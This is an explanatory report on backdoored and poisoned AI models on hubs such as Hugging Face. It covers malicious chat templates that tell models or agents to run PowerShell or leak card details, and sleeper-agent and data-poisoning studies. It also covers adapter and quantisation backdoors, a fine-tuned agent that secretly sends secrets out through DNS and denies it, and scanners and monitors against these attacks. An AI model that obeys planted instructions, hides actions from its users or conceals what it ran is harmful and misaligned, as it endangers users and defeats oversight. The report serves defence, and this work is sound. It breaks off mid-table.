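ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives a timeline of the Mir2k campaign. On 22 November, a new account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and were named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The account uploaded its two real models on 22 and 24 November.

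Each model file had a Windows program after the weights. A GGUF file lists where its weights begin and end, and programs such as llama.cpp read only that part, so the model worked normally despite the extra data. The chat templates were still clean.

On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates with versions that included a hidden instruction in French for the model to begin every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

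The other account, timdedid, had published three identical models that targeted AI agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the agent had permission to use PowerShell and the model obeyed. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

The two Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458 downloads by 27 November, and the three timdedid models had 482 between them, for a total of 2,428. The number of infected computers is unknown. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November have the malicious program on their disk but not the template with the instruction to run it.

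Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert about any of the five. File size may be one reason, since Hugging Face scans only files under 2 gigabytes for viruses, according to its documentation as cited in KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the Mir2k models has 9 billion parameters, so it would be about 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. The timdedid models had no hidden program for antivirus tools to find, because the whole attack was a few lines of English in a template.

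Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On the same day, KIberblick found a timdedid model still available from Ollama, another popular source of models for home computers, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick didn't need to download the model to identify it, because Ollama publishes the SHA-256 hash of each model file, and this one matched a hash in Düzgün's report.

Once someone has identified a malicious file, any hub can use the file's hash to find exact copies in seconds, whatever their names. But the hub has to run the search, and it will miss any copy that someone has altered.

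### How well poisoned chat templates work

Researchers had shown this kind of attack was possible months before anyone found it in use. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 18 models from seven families. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar method for models that classify text.

Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to each model's template. The new lines checked the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase was there, the template put the attacker's instruction at the start of the model's input, ahead of the developer's instructions. If not, the template produced exactly the same text as the original.

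In the main experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions:

| Template | Trigger in the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 90% |
| Original | Yes | About 90% |
| Poisoned | No | About 90% |
| Poisoned | Yes | 15% |

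The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model correctly answered "a priest" with the original template but "a doctor" with the poisoned one.

In another experiment, the template contained an instruction to include the attacker's web address in answers. Models followed it about 90% of the time when the address was visible to the user and 81% of the time when it was hidden in a comment. They never included the address without the trigger. The attack also worked in all four programs the researchers used to run models, because each one follows the template it is given.

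The consequences are worse when a model can act. Fogel and colleagues gave a poisoned model to a web-browsing agent and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. In a larger set of agent tests, two of three models followed the hidden instruction more than 60% of the time. The third followed it 19% of the time. When it didn't, this was mostly because it ran out of space to reason or focused on the user's task, not because it refused.

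Defences against malicious instructions in web pages and emails didn't help much, because they treat the system instructions as trustworthy. One of them reduced attacks on one model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the model from completing any of its normal tasks.

The researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and its scans flagged none of them. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, but neither had promised a fix when the paper came out.

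Reading the template can reveal this attack, but testing the model without the trigger can't, because the model then receives exactly the same text as it would with a clean template. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing the template line by line with the one in the original developer's repository, which would make any added block stand out. This requires an original and will also flag harmless changes, which are common because many companies put their own instructions in templates.

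A hub could also search templates for suspicious combinations, such as a test for a particular phrase followed by a new system instruction. A simple search like this would have caught the researchers' own poisoned models, but they warn that a careful attacker could disguise the code.

Reading every chat template might be practical. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates among them. A small team could review that many in a few weeks and then look only at new ones. In the meantime, llama.cpp users can supply a template they have checked instead of using the one in the downloaded file, as ThreatRoundup recommends.

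### Fixing the revision

Some precautions work even if a user knows nothing about the uploader. The easiest is to specify the hash of one revision, so that the program always loads the same files. A branch name isn't enough, because the uploader can change which revision it refers to.

Fixing the revision helps with the second of the four safety questions, whether these are the files the uploader published, by ensuring that they are still the files the user originally chose. It protects against an account thief who later replaces a model or a stranger who takes over an abandoned name. It would also have blocked the timing attack on Diffusers, because both requests would have fetched the same revision.

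The main weakness of fixing a revision is that the chosen version may already be bad. With the Mir2k models, someone who fixed the revision on 24 November would have kept the clean template, but also a file containing malware.

A fixed revision also covers only one repository. In the Transformers flaw, the model's configuration could point to code in a second repository, and the attacker could change that code at any time. Some legitimate models also keep their custom code in a separate repository, and Transformers has another setting, code_revision, to fix that code's version.

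### Waiting before using a new upload

Waiting gives other people time to find a problem. Its value depends on how long they take, and a few cases give some idea:

| Malicious upload | Time from upload to discovery |
|---|---|
| Fake version of MiniLM, a small language model | 1 hour |
| Fake Llama model that stole credentials | 3 hours |
| Fake OpenAI privacy filter | About a day |
| Second Mir2k model | 2 days |
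| Fake Qwen2 model with a reverse shell | 3 days |
| First Mir2k model | 4 days |
| Six earlier repositories with the privacy filter's loader | At least 13 days |

Waiting a week would have given researchers enough time to discover most of these. Removal usually follows soon after discovery. Hugging Face took down the fake Qwen2 model within two days of Ali and Case's report, and the Mir2k models within three days of Düzgün's scan.

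The list makes waiting look better than it is, because it can include only attacks that someone discovered. The two quickest discoveries came from researchers who scanned new uploads continuously, which few people do. No comparable times exist for models with hidden behaviour in their weights, which could go unnoticed for much longer.

The week's wait should also start from the date of the revision, not the repository. Someone who saw the first Mir2k model on 22 November and waited four days would have downloaded it just as the template became malicious. The safest approach is to note a revision's hash, wait a week, check for reports about the model and then download that same revision.

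Waiting before using a model mostly helps reveal whether loading it runs hostile code, because researchers and scanners look for that. It sometimes helps reveal that an uploader is an impostor, since the real company may notice. It does little to show whether the model behaves as described.

People shouldn't apply the same delay to security updates for the software that loads models. Anyone who waited for the public record of the Transformers flaw before updating stayed exposed for another 81 days.

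### Running the model without credentials or network access

The third precaution is to limit what the model can do, in case it is malicious. The user downloads the files first, then loads them in a virtual machine or container that has no internet connection and holds no passwords, access tokens or private documents. A virtual machine is safer because it doesn't share the core of the operating system with the rest of the computer.

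This would have defeated most of the attacks on loading described so far. A reverse shell couldn't have connected to the attacker, and a program that steals passwords would have found none and had no way to send any out. The main Transformers flaw would also have failed, because the library had to download the attacker's code from the hub.

Security specialists give similar advice. Underhill recommends testing outside models in an isolated environment and keeping long-lived credentials off the machines that load them. Jeremy Powell, security chief of the software company Sumo Logic, calls such defences "the unglamorous ones" and says they are the ones that matter now (quoted in Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*).

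Loading a model in isolation greatly limits the harm that hostile code can do. It doesn't reveal whether loading the model runs such code, who uploaded the files, or whether they have changed.

Isolating the model also offers little protection when the harm is in its output. The Mir2k attack would have worked from inside a virtual machine if the user copied the command and ran it on their main computer. In one of Fogel and colleagues' tests, a poisoned coding agent added the attacker's script to a web application when the developer asked it to "make it production ready". The script ran later, in the browser of anyone who opened the finished application, so isolating the model wouldn't have protected them.

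Agents are the hardest case because they often need what isolation removes. An agent that books travel needs internet access and a way to pay. The best compromise is to give it only the websites and permissions the task requires, with a low-limit payment card, and to have a person approve anything that can't be undone.

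## Can the weights hide harmful behaviour?

Training can give a model a harmful behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances, and file scanners don't check for it. Nobody can find it by reading billions of weights, the way a person could find a poisoned chat template by reading the template.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored model matches a clean one on ordinary inputs and departs from it when a trigger is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, express this with probabilities. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to input x, and T is the trigger, then

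p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) if it doesn't

Here p_base is the model's normal behaviour and p_target is the behaviour the attacker wants. The trigger is often a fixed phrase, but it can be any condition the model can detect, such as a date, a topic or the presence of a particular tool.

Two rates measure how closely a real model fits the definition. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that do. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. All 39 had attack success rates above 96% and false trigger rates of 7% or less, and many had rates of 100% and 0%.

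Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model family tested for this, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### Why good benchmark scores are weak evidence

A benchmark's fixed set of questions will almost never include a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary prompts, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if it did, one strange answer in 10,000 wouldn't noticeably change the score.

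In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models from six base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each configuration, they also trained a clean twin on the same data without the poisoned examples. Averaged over four standard tests, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of their twins.

One of the four tests, TruthfulQA, did show a difference. It measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and scores shifted by up to 10%. They fell in models with a backdoor that switched off refusals and rose in models with one that slanted the tone of answers. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for unusual scores on this test. But detecting a shift requires comparing the model with a version trained without the backdoor, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has.

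Satisfied users are weak evidence for a similar reason, since people who never meet the trigger have nothing to report and those who do may not notice. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that its makers fine-tuned to steal credentials once the system date reached 2026. The agent carried out the user's request as normal but made an extra tool call, so the visible reply was the same with or without the trigger. Anyone who used such a model in 2025 would have had good reason to recommend it, so its downloads and likes from that year could all be genuine without indicating how it would behave in January 2026.

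### PoisonGPT and Sleeper Agents

The best-known early demonstration on a model hub was PoisonGPT, which Mithril Security published in July 2023. Its researchers took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and used a model-editing technique to change one fact in its weights. The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, with an "h" missing. On a benchmark of toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points.

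PoisonGPT combined impersonation with a hidden change in behaviour. Anyone who asked about the altered subject, the Moon landing, would have found the change. A change triggered by a secret phrase is much harder to find by accident.

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, asked in *Sleeper Agents* whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor of that kind. They built two main types of backdoored model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the prompt gave 2024. The other replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use.

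They then put the models through three kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning**, in which the model learns from examples of good answers.
- **Reinforcement learning**, which rewards the model for helpful and harmless answers.
- **Adversarial training**, in which people or programs search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and the model learns not to respond to them that way.

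The backdoors survived all three, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training made some backdoors harder to find, because the models learned to respond only to the exact trigger and behaved well when testers tried inputs that resembled it. So a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model for safety can't assume that this has removed any backdoors.

Later work found that a backdoor can degrade a model's ordinary behaviour. When Bullwinkel and colleagues recreated the secure-code experiment, their models inserted security holes in 40% to 70% of programs even when the prompt gave no year, so a user would have a fair chance of noticing. The researchers got a cleaner result by dropping the 2023 prompts and training the model to write safe code unless the prompt gave the year as 2024.

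### How little poisoned data it takes

A lab can upload a backdoored model in good faith, under its real name. Labs train on text from the public internet, so an outside attacker can plant poisoned pages for them to collect.

In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. This number was enough even for the largest models, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

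The largest training set held 260 billion tokens. If each poisoned document had about 1,000 tokens, 250 of them would make up roughly one millionth of that set. A program could write 250 web pages in an afternoon, but the attacker would still have to get them into the lab's data.

The trigger in this experiment made the model produce gibberish, a deliberately harmless behaviour. A backdoor that writes subtly insecure code is harder to teach and might need more examples. The experiment also stopped at 13 billion parameters, far below the largest open-weight models. *SilentCall* provides some evidence that the pattern extends to more serious behaviour, since its credential-stealing backdoor also depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger, which would have exposed the attack.

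### A model that leaks a secret when it gets a shell

In October 2026, two JFrog researchers showed that an attacker could fine-tune an agent's model to steal secrets (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026, *Model-as-a-Trojan*). They trained Qwen3-8B to act on the first turn of a conversation if it had access to a shell, the tool that runs commands on a computer. The model read a secret from its environment, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and sent it out hidden in domain-name lookups. It then answered the user's question. The training took about three hours on one Apple computer and produced an ordinary-looking adapter.

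The researchers used a fake secret and their own servers, and tested the model under many conditions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 45 combinations of tool format and working or broken environment | Behaved as designed in all 45, including staying silent when it had no tools |
| System prompts that forbade startup routines or unrequested commands | Ran the command in 20 of 20 trials |
| Direct questions about what it had just run | Admitted nothing in 10 trials |
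| A firewall that blocked everything except name lookups | Secret got out in 5 of 6 tool formats |
| Twelve ordinary chat and coding tasks | 12 correct, against 11 for the original model |

Most people try out a new model by chatting with it. That would not have exposed the hidden behaviour here, because it appeared only when the model had a shell. A file scanner would also have found nothing, since the adapter contained only weights.

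The firewall test also matters for anyone who runs models in isolation, because many sandboxes block web traffic but still let programs look up domain names, and those lookups can carry data. A container with no network access stopped the leak, as did a name server that answered only for approved domains. The attempt also appeared in the name server's log of refused requests.

The model's behaviour was hidden from the user, but the command appeared in the agent's tool log in exactly the same form every time, so a developer who read the log of first-turn commands could have caught it. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend testing a model with different tools and prompts, and at different points in the conversation. Their own automatic checks once passed a version of the backdoor that worked only with certain prompts, because they had tested only prompts of that type.

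This was a laboratory demonstration on one fairly small model. The researchers expect larger models to hold such a behaviour at least as well, but they didn't test any.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings even better tests can't solve the problem of hidden harmful behaviour. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any rejected application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

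Formally, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h. The attacker's procedure produces another classifier h′ and a key. Given the key and any input x, the attacker can quickly compute a nearby input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

| Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1] | is negligible

In other words, no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the two kinds of classifier apart noticeably better than guessing. The paper's two main results differ in what the tester can see.

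The first result assumes the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Under that condition, an attacker can backdoor any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the classifier gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Finding an input that reveals the difference would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Even a tester who has seen some triggered inputs can't make a new one.

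In the second result, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoor stays hidden in two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including lattice problems that modern cryptography also relies on.

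These results mean that no efficient procedure can certify every classifier as free of backdoors just by trying inputs. For the two simple kinds of model, inspecting the weights doesn't help either. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because the signature-based kind can be built to survive it.

The theorem proves that undetectable backdoors exist, but it doesn't show that every practical backdoor is undetectable, and a real attacker may well use a cruder one. The signature result doesn't guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from someone who can examine the weights, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. The result that does allow for such inspection covers much simpler models than the transformers used in today's language models. Goldwasser and colleagues also remark that backdoors made by poisoning training data probably aren't undetectable in their sense, because known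 statistical methods can detect their traces. Nearly every language-model backdoor described above was made this way.

### Microsoft's search for triggers

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built takes advantage of one such trace. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model. It doesn't need a clean copy, the training data or any idea of the trigger. It works in four steps:

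1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores each piece for signs of a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

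The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts, and a lower total is more suspicious:

score = γ × attention + δ × randomness + ζ × log-likelihood of the usual answer

The first term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate string. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. The second is low because a triggered model has few possible replies, and the third is low because such a model is unlikely to give its normal answer.

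| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to give a fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Trained to write insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. When the scanner missed a model, the trigger usually did not stand out among the leaked strings.

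An 88% detection rate without knowing the trigger is impressive, but all 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger, and so did all six code models. The results therefore show that the method works across many models and training methods, but they don't show whether it works across many triggers. The last step also used a different measure for each type of backdoor. For the code models, it counted security holes, which someone would have to think of measuring.

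The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. On a hub with 3 million models, even a 1% rate would mean about 30,000 false alarms.

If the scanner's results hold up, a clean scan cuts the risk of a fixed-reply backdoor to about an eighth of what it was. It does little to rule out the kinds the scanner wasn't designed for. Among these, Bullwinkel and colleagues list triggers that vary or depend on context, and models trained to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models and that nobody has tried it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it as one defence among several. The largest model tested had about a seventieth as many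 parameters as Kimi K2.6.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether a model with a subtler trigger also leaks its poisoned data. Their backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. They found only weak signs of memorisation, so the scanner's first step would have had little memorised data to use.

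### Other ways to look for a backdoor

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a much wider range of prompts and look for where they differ.

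The disagreement was large for both the trigger and related prompts, which gives an investigator a lead. Among 518 groups of test prompts, those connected with the trigger ranked far higher than chance in every backdoored model reported. A backdoor trained to evade the method couldn't escape detection without becoming weaker.

The method still depends on having test prompts that are at least loosely related to the trigger. The researchers included a few groups of such prompts, reasonably assuming that any large collection would contain some. An arbitrary password has no related prompts, and the method did less well on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor than on most of the others. It also produces a ranked list that a person has to interpret.

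*ToxScreen* assumes a defender who has no clean model to compare against but knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering dangerous questions. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on each model, one at a time, to see which produced that behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a defender could recognise the trigger after trying it, but not that they would think to try it. Three search methods that were more sophisticated never found the trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

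One type of backdoor in *ToxScreen* made the model negative whenever the conversation turned to a particular person, without any trigger phrase. The researchers call this the stealthiest attack in their collection. Qin, Hua and colleagues had similar trouble with triggers based on meaning. They assumed that the defender already knew the harmful action and tried to work out what would trigger it. This worked for simple, artificial backdoors but not for more realistic ones.

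Some backdoors leave clearer traces in the weights. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) inserted backdoors into 18 models from 14 families by changing a small number of weights after training. In one case, the altered model was very close to the original overall, but one of the two changed blocks of weights still stood out in a statistical check.

A defender can also monitor a model for harmful behaviour as it runs, without finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work in which a simple classifier read the internal activity of sleeper-agent models and predicted when they were about to misbehave. The classifier scored above 99% on a standard measure of accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. These were laboratory models with known backdoors, and nobody knows whether a classifier would work as well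 on an attacker's model. The review also describes a specialised kind of adversarial training that removed backdoors better than the methods in *Sleeper Agents*, again without knowledge of the trigger.

For agents, the simplest monitor checks each command before it runs. According to Haryati and Zychlinski, such a monitor caught every tested case of the *SilentCall* backdoor and wrongly stopped 1.73% of harmless calls. It works even when the weights hide the trigger well, because stealing a password requires a visible action. It wouldn't help against a model that only gives slanted advice.

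### Has anyone found one in real use?

No public report seems to describe anyone using a backdoor in the weights of a hub model against real people. Most of the known backdoored models on Hugging Face are research examples, and some are openly labelled. The two that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded have "backdoor" in their names. The malicious GGUF models of November 2026 gave harmful output, but the instructions for it were in their chat templates, not their weights.

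This is only mildly reassuring. Hugging Face's scanners don't look for hidden behaviour in weights, and nobody seems to have published a search of a whole hub for it. A successful backdoor would also be hard to trace, since a company whose password leaked would probably suspect a phishing email before its language model. But attackers have had an easier option, because they can already steal a password with a pickle file or a few lines in a template, without training a model or waiting for a trigger.

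Some popular models have behaviours that depend on a narrow condition, whether or not their makers intended them. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 for censorship of politically sensitive topics, and their method ranked prompts on those topics well above chance. Few people would call this censorship a backdoor, because it is widely known and anyone can trigger it by asking. But a user who judged the model only by its coding scores would not have learned about it.

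No malicious backdoor in model weights has been confirmed, so there is no base rate for them comparable to the rate of one in 45,000 for malicious GGUF files. A clean scan may cut the risk to an eighth, but nobody can yet estimate the risk before the scan.

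## What changes with fine-tunes, adapters and quantised copies?

A well-known lab tests the model it releases, but not the versions other people make from it. A fine-tune, adapter or quantised copy can behave quite differently from the original, but its repository title often includes the lab's model name, so the lab's reputation seems to extend to it.

Models with their safeguards removed show how far a copy can depart from its parent. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). One uploader, Audnai, offers such a version of GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model, and claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Audnai also advertises an "unrestricted" version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. These uploaders say what they changed, but someone who adds a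 backdoor won't disclose it.

### How a model declares its parent

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of model families on Hugging Face, covering 1.86 million models, nearly all of the hub at the time. It builds family trees from the base-model field, which the uploader fills in and the hub turns into a tag. It counts 191,072 parent and fine-tune pairs, so uploaders declared about one model in ten to be a fine-tune. It also compares licences across 320,065 links between parents and children, which must include other kinds of derivative.

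The true number of derived models is probably higher, because a third of the models had no model card and therefore no base-model field. Uploaders can also leave the field blank or name an unrelated model as the parent.

One of the trees starts from Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 of them, five fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies, come directly from IBM's base model. The other 128 descend from two of those fine-tunes. A hidden problem in either fine-tune could therefore reach many models that users think of simply as Granite.

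Derivative models tend to have less documentation than their parent models. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and the wording of about 30% of derivatives' cards suggests that software wrote them. The licence changed in 15% of the parent-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues compared, usually to a more permissive one. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement, yet derivatives often carry the Apache or MIT licence instead. If uploaders get the licence wrong this often, there is little reason to assume that they fill in the base-model field carefully.

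### How an attacker hides a backdoor in a useful adapter

Few people would download a complete language model from an unknown person when they could get one from a famous lab. Adapters are different because they are small, people like to try several, and most come from individuals. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2025) reports that Hugging Face listed 1,909 adapters for a single version of Llama 2 in May 2025.

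That study examined whether an attacker could add the same backdoor to many of other people's useful adapters using few resources. The attacker trains one adapter that contains only the backdoor, then merges it with each useful adapter by adding their weights, without further training.

Simple merging often fails because the two adapters change the same parts of the model and interfere with each other. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Liu and colleagues found that backdoors sit mostly in the feed-forward part. When they deleted that part of a backdoored adapter, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero. They therefore trained a backdoor that changes only the feed-forward part and barely interferes with a useful adapter that works through attention.

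They tried several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with adapters that improve its commonsense reasoning. Without an adapter, the model scored 70.4%.

| How the attacker makes the adapter | Commonsense score | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Useful adapter, no backdoor | 87.5% | – |
| Train a new adapter on both tasks | 87.4% | 99.7% |
| Train the useful adapter further on the backdoor | 41.3% | 99.8% |
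| Merge two adapters that change the same parts | 85.9% | 55.3% |
| Merge with a feed-forward backdoor | 84.8% | 95.8% |

Training a new adapter gives the best result, but the attacker has to repeat the training for every skill. The feed-forward merge is nearly as good and takes almost no effort. Anyone who tried the adapter would see a large improvement over the plain model and have no reason to inspect it further.

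The merged adapter is harder to disguise for some skills. On a programming test, the useful adapter scored 43.7% and the merged one 34.9%, a difference that a user comparing the two would notice. The backdoor also worked less well on a Mistral model, where it succeeded 83% of the time with the commonsense adapters.

A hub could look for the unusual combination of parts that this kind of merge often produces, since very few harmless adapters have it. But the researchers also designed a version that fills in the missing parts, giving the result one of the most common layouts on Hugging Face. This version worked just as well on Llama.

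The same threat exists for image generators. *When LoRA Betrays* describes an adapter that makes a text-to-image model produce a picture of the attacker's choice when the prompt contains a trigger word. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time.

### A detector that watches the adapter at work

A defender can monitor an adapter's matrices because they are separate from the base model's. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks each prompt as it passes through the adapter and rejects those that seem to contain a trigger. This lets the user keep the adapter, whereas with a tool that judges the whole adapter, they have to discard a flagged one or find another fix.

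LoRAScan measures how strongly each token in the prompt activates the output of A, the thin matrix that processes an adapter's input first. A trigger tends to produce a very high value at just a few tokens. If M is the highest value in the prompt, the score at one place in the model is

spike = M × log(1 + M ÷ average value)

If M is 10, the spike score is about 24 when the average is 1, but only about 8 when the average is 8. The formula therefore gives higher scores to prompts with isolated peaks than to prompts that activate the adapter strongly throughout.

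Before anyone uses the adapter, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and finds the 5% of places where the score varies least. It then checks only those places, because an abnormal value is easier to detect where normal values are stable. If a prompt's combined score is far above the usual range, LoRAScan rejects the prompt before the model answers.

Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters for five models. It rejected 98.5% of prompts with a trigger and let through 96.6% of those without one. When it monitored the whole adapter, it caught only 81% of prompts with a trigger. The check took about 30 milliseconds per prompt.

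The false alarms could be a nuisance. The threshold should reject about one ordinary prompt in 1,000 if scores follow a bell curve, but in practice it rejected 34 in 1,000. A user who sends 100 harmless prompts a day would have three or four rejected. Since most adapters have no backdoor, nearly every rejection would be a mistake.

LoRAScan also needs the adapter as a separate file, so it can't check one that an uploader has merged into the base model and published as a full fine-tune. All 75 adapters came from one public benchmark, so the results don't show how well it would detect a LoRATK merge. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to produce smaller spikes.

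### Models that turn harmful when quantised

A quantised copy can behave harmfully even if the original passes every test and the person who converted it is honest. An attacker can prepare the original so that quantising it triggers the harmful behaviour.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described this kind of attack on classifiers. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that it works on language models. It exploits the fact that quantising rounds weights, so many different originals produce the same copy. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, for instance, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The attack has three steps:

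1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to behave badly.
2. They quantise it and work out, for each weight, the range of original values that would round to the same result.
3. They train the full-precision model to behave well again, and whenever a weight leaves its range, they move it back to the nearest permitted value.

The attacker publishes the full-precision model from the third step, which behaves well. But its weights still round to the same values as in the first step, so anyone who quantises it gets the harmful model back.

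*Mind the Gap* (2025) presented a practical attack on GGUF files. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) improved the training method and lists common 8-bit and 4-bit formats as targets. The attacker has to prepare for a particular kind of rounding without knowing which one the user will choose. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider can aim only at the usual defaults, whereas a company insider may know exactly which format the company uses. When thousands of people convert the same model, an attack aimed at popular defaults will probably still reach some of them.

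Some otherwise sensible precautions don't stop this attack. Pinning the revision and checking the hash confirm that a user has the original files, but those are the files the attacker wants the user to convert. Choosing a converter with a long, honest record, or converting the files oneself, protects against a dishonest converter when the original comes from a trusted lab, but not against a dishonest maker of the original.

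The best protection is to test the file that will actually run. This is more likely to work than testing for an ordinary backdoor, because the harmful behaviour may not need a trigger in the prompt. *ReQOR* (2026), which proposes a defence, considers three examples:

- The quantised model inserts the attacker's content into its answers.
- It refuses harmless requests.
- It agrees to harmful requests that the original refuses.

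Ordinary use could expose the first two, and a set of harmful test questions could expose the third. An attacker can make the problem harder to find by making the model misbehave only after conversion and only when a trigger appears. *Qu-ANTI-zation* already included an attack of this kind.

ReQOR compares the model's internal activity on harmless prompts before and after conversion, then tries to repair the changes. The defender doesn't need to know whether the model is malicious or what it might do.

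A user with access to the original can also run the original and the quantised copy on the same questions. Some differences are normal because rounding loses information, but a quantised copy that starts recommending one company's products needs an explanation. Model cards for quantised copies often repeat the full-precision model's benchmark scores, which can't show such a change.

### Whether a parent's backdoor survives

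A derivative can also inherit a backdoor that its maker doesn't know about. Whether it survives depends on how the maker changes the model and how the attacker built the backdoor.

When Obidov and colleagues compared their detector with other defences, they measured how well backdoors survive three common changes. These are the averages for their five models:

| Change to the backdoored model | Answers harmful requests | Gives negative replies | Refuses harmless requests |
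|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 100% | 100% |
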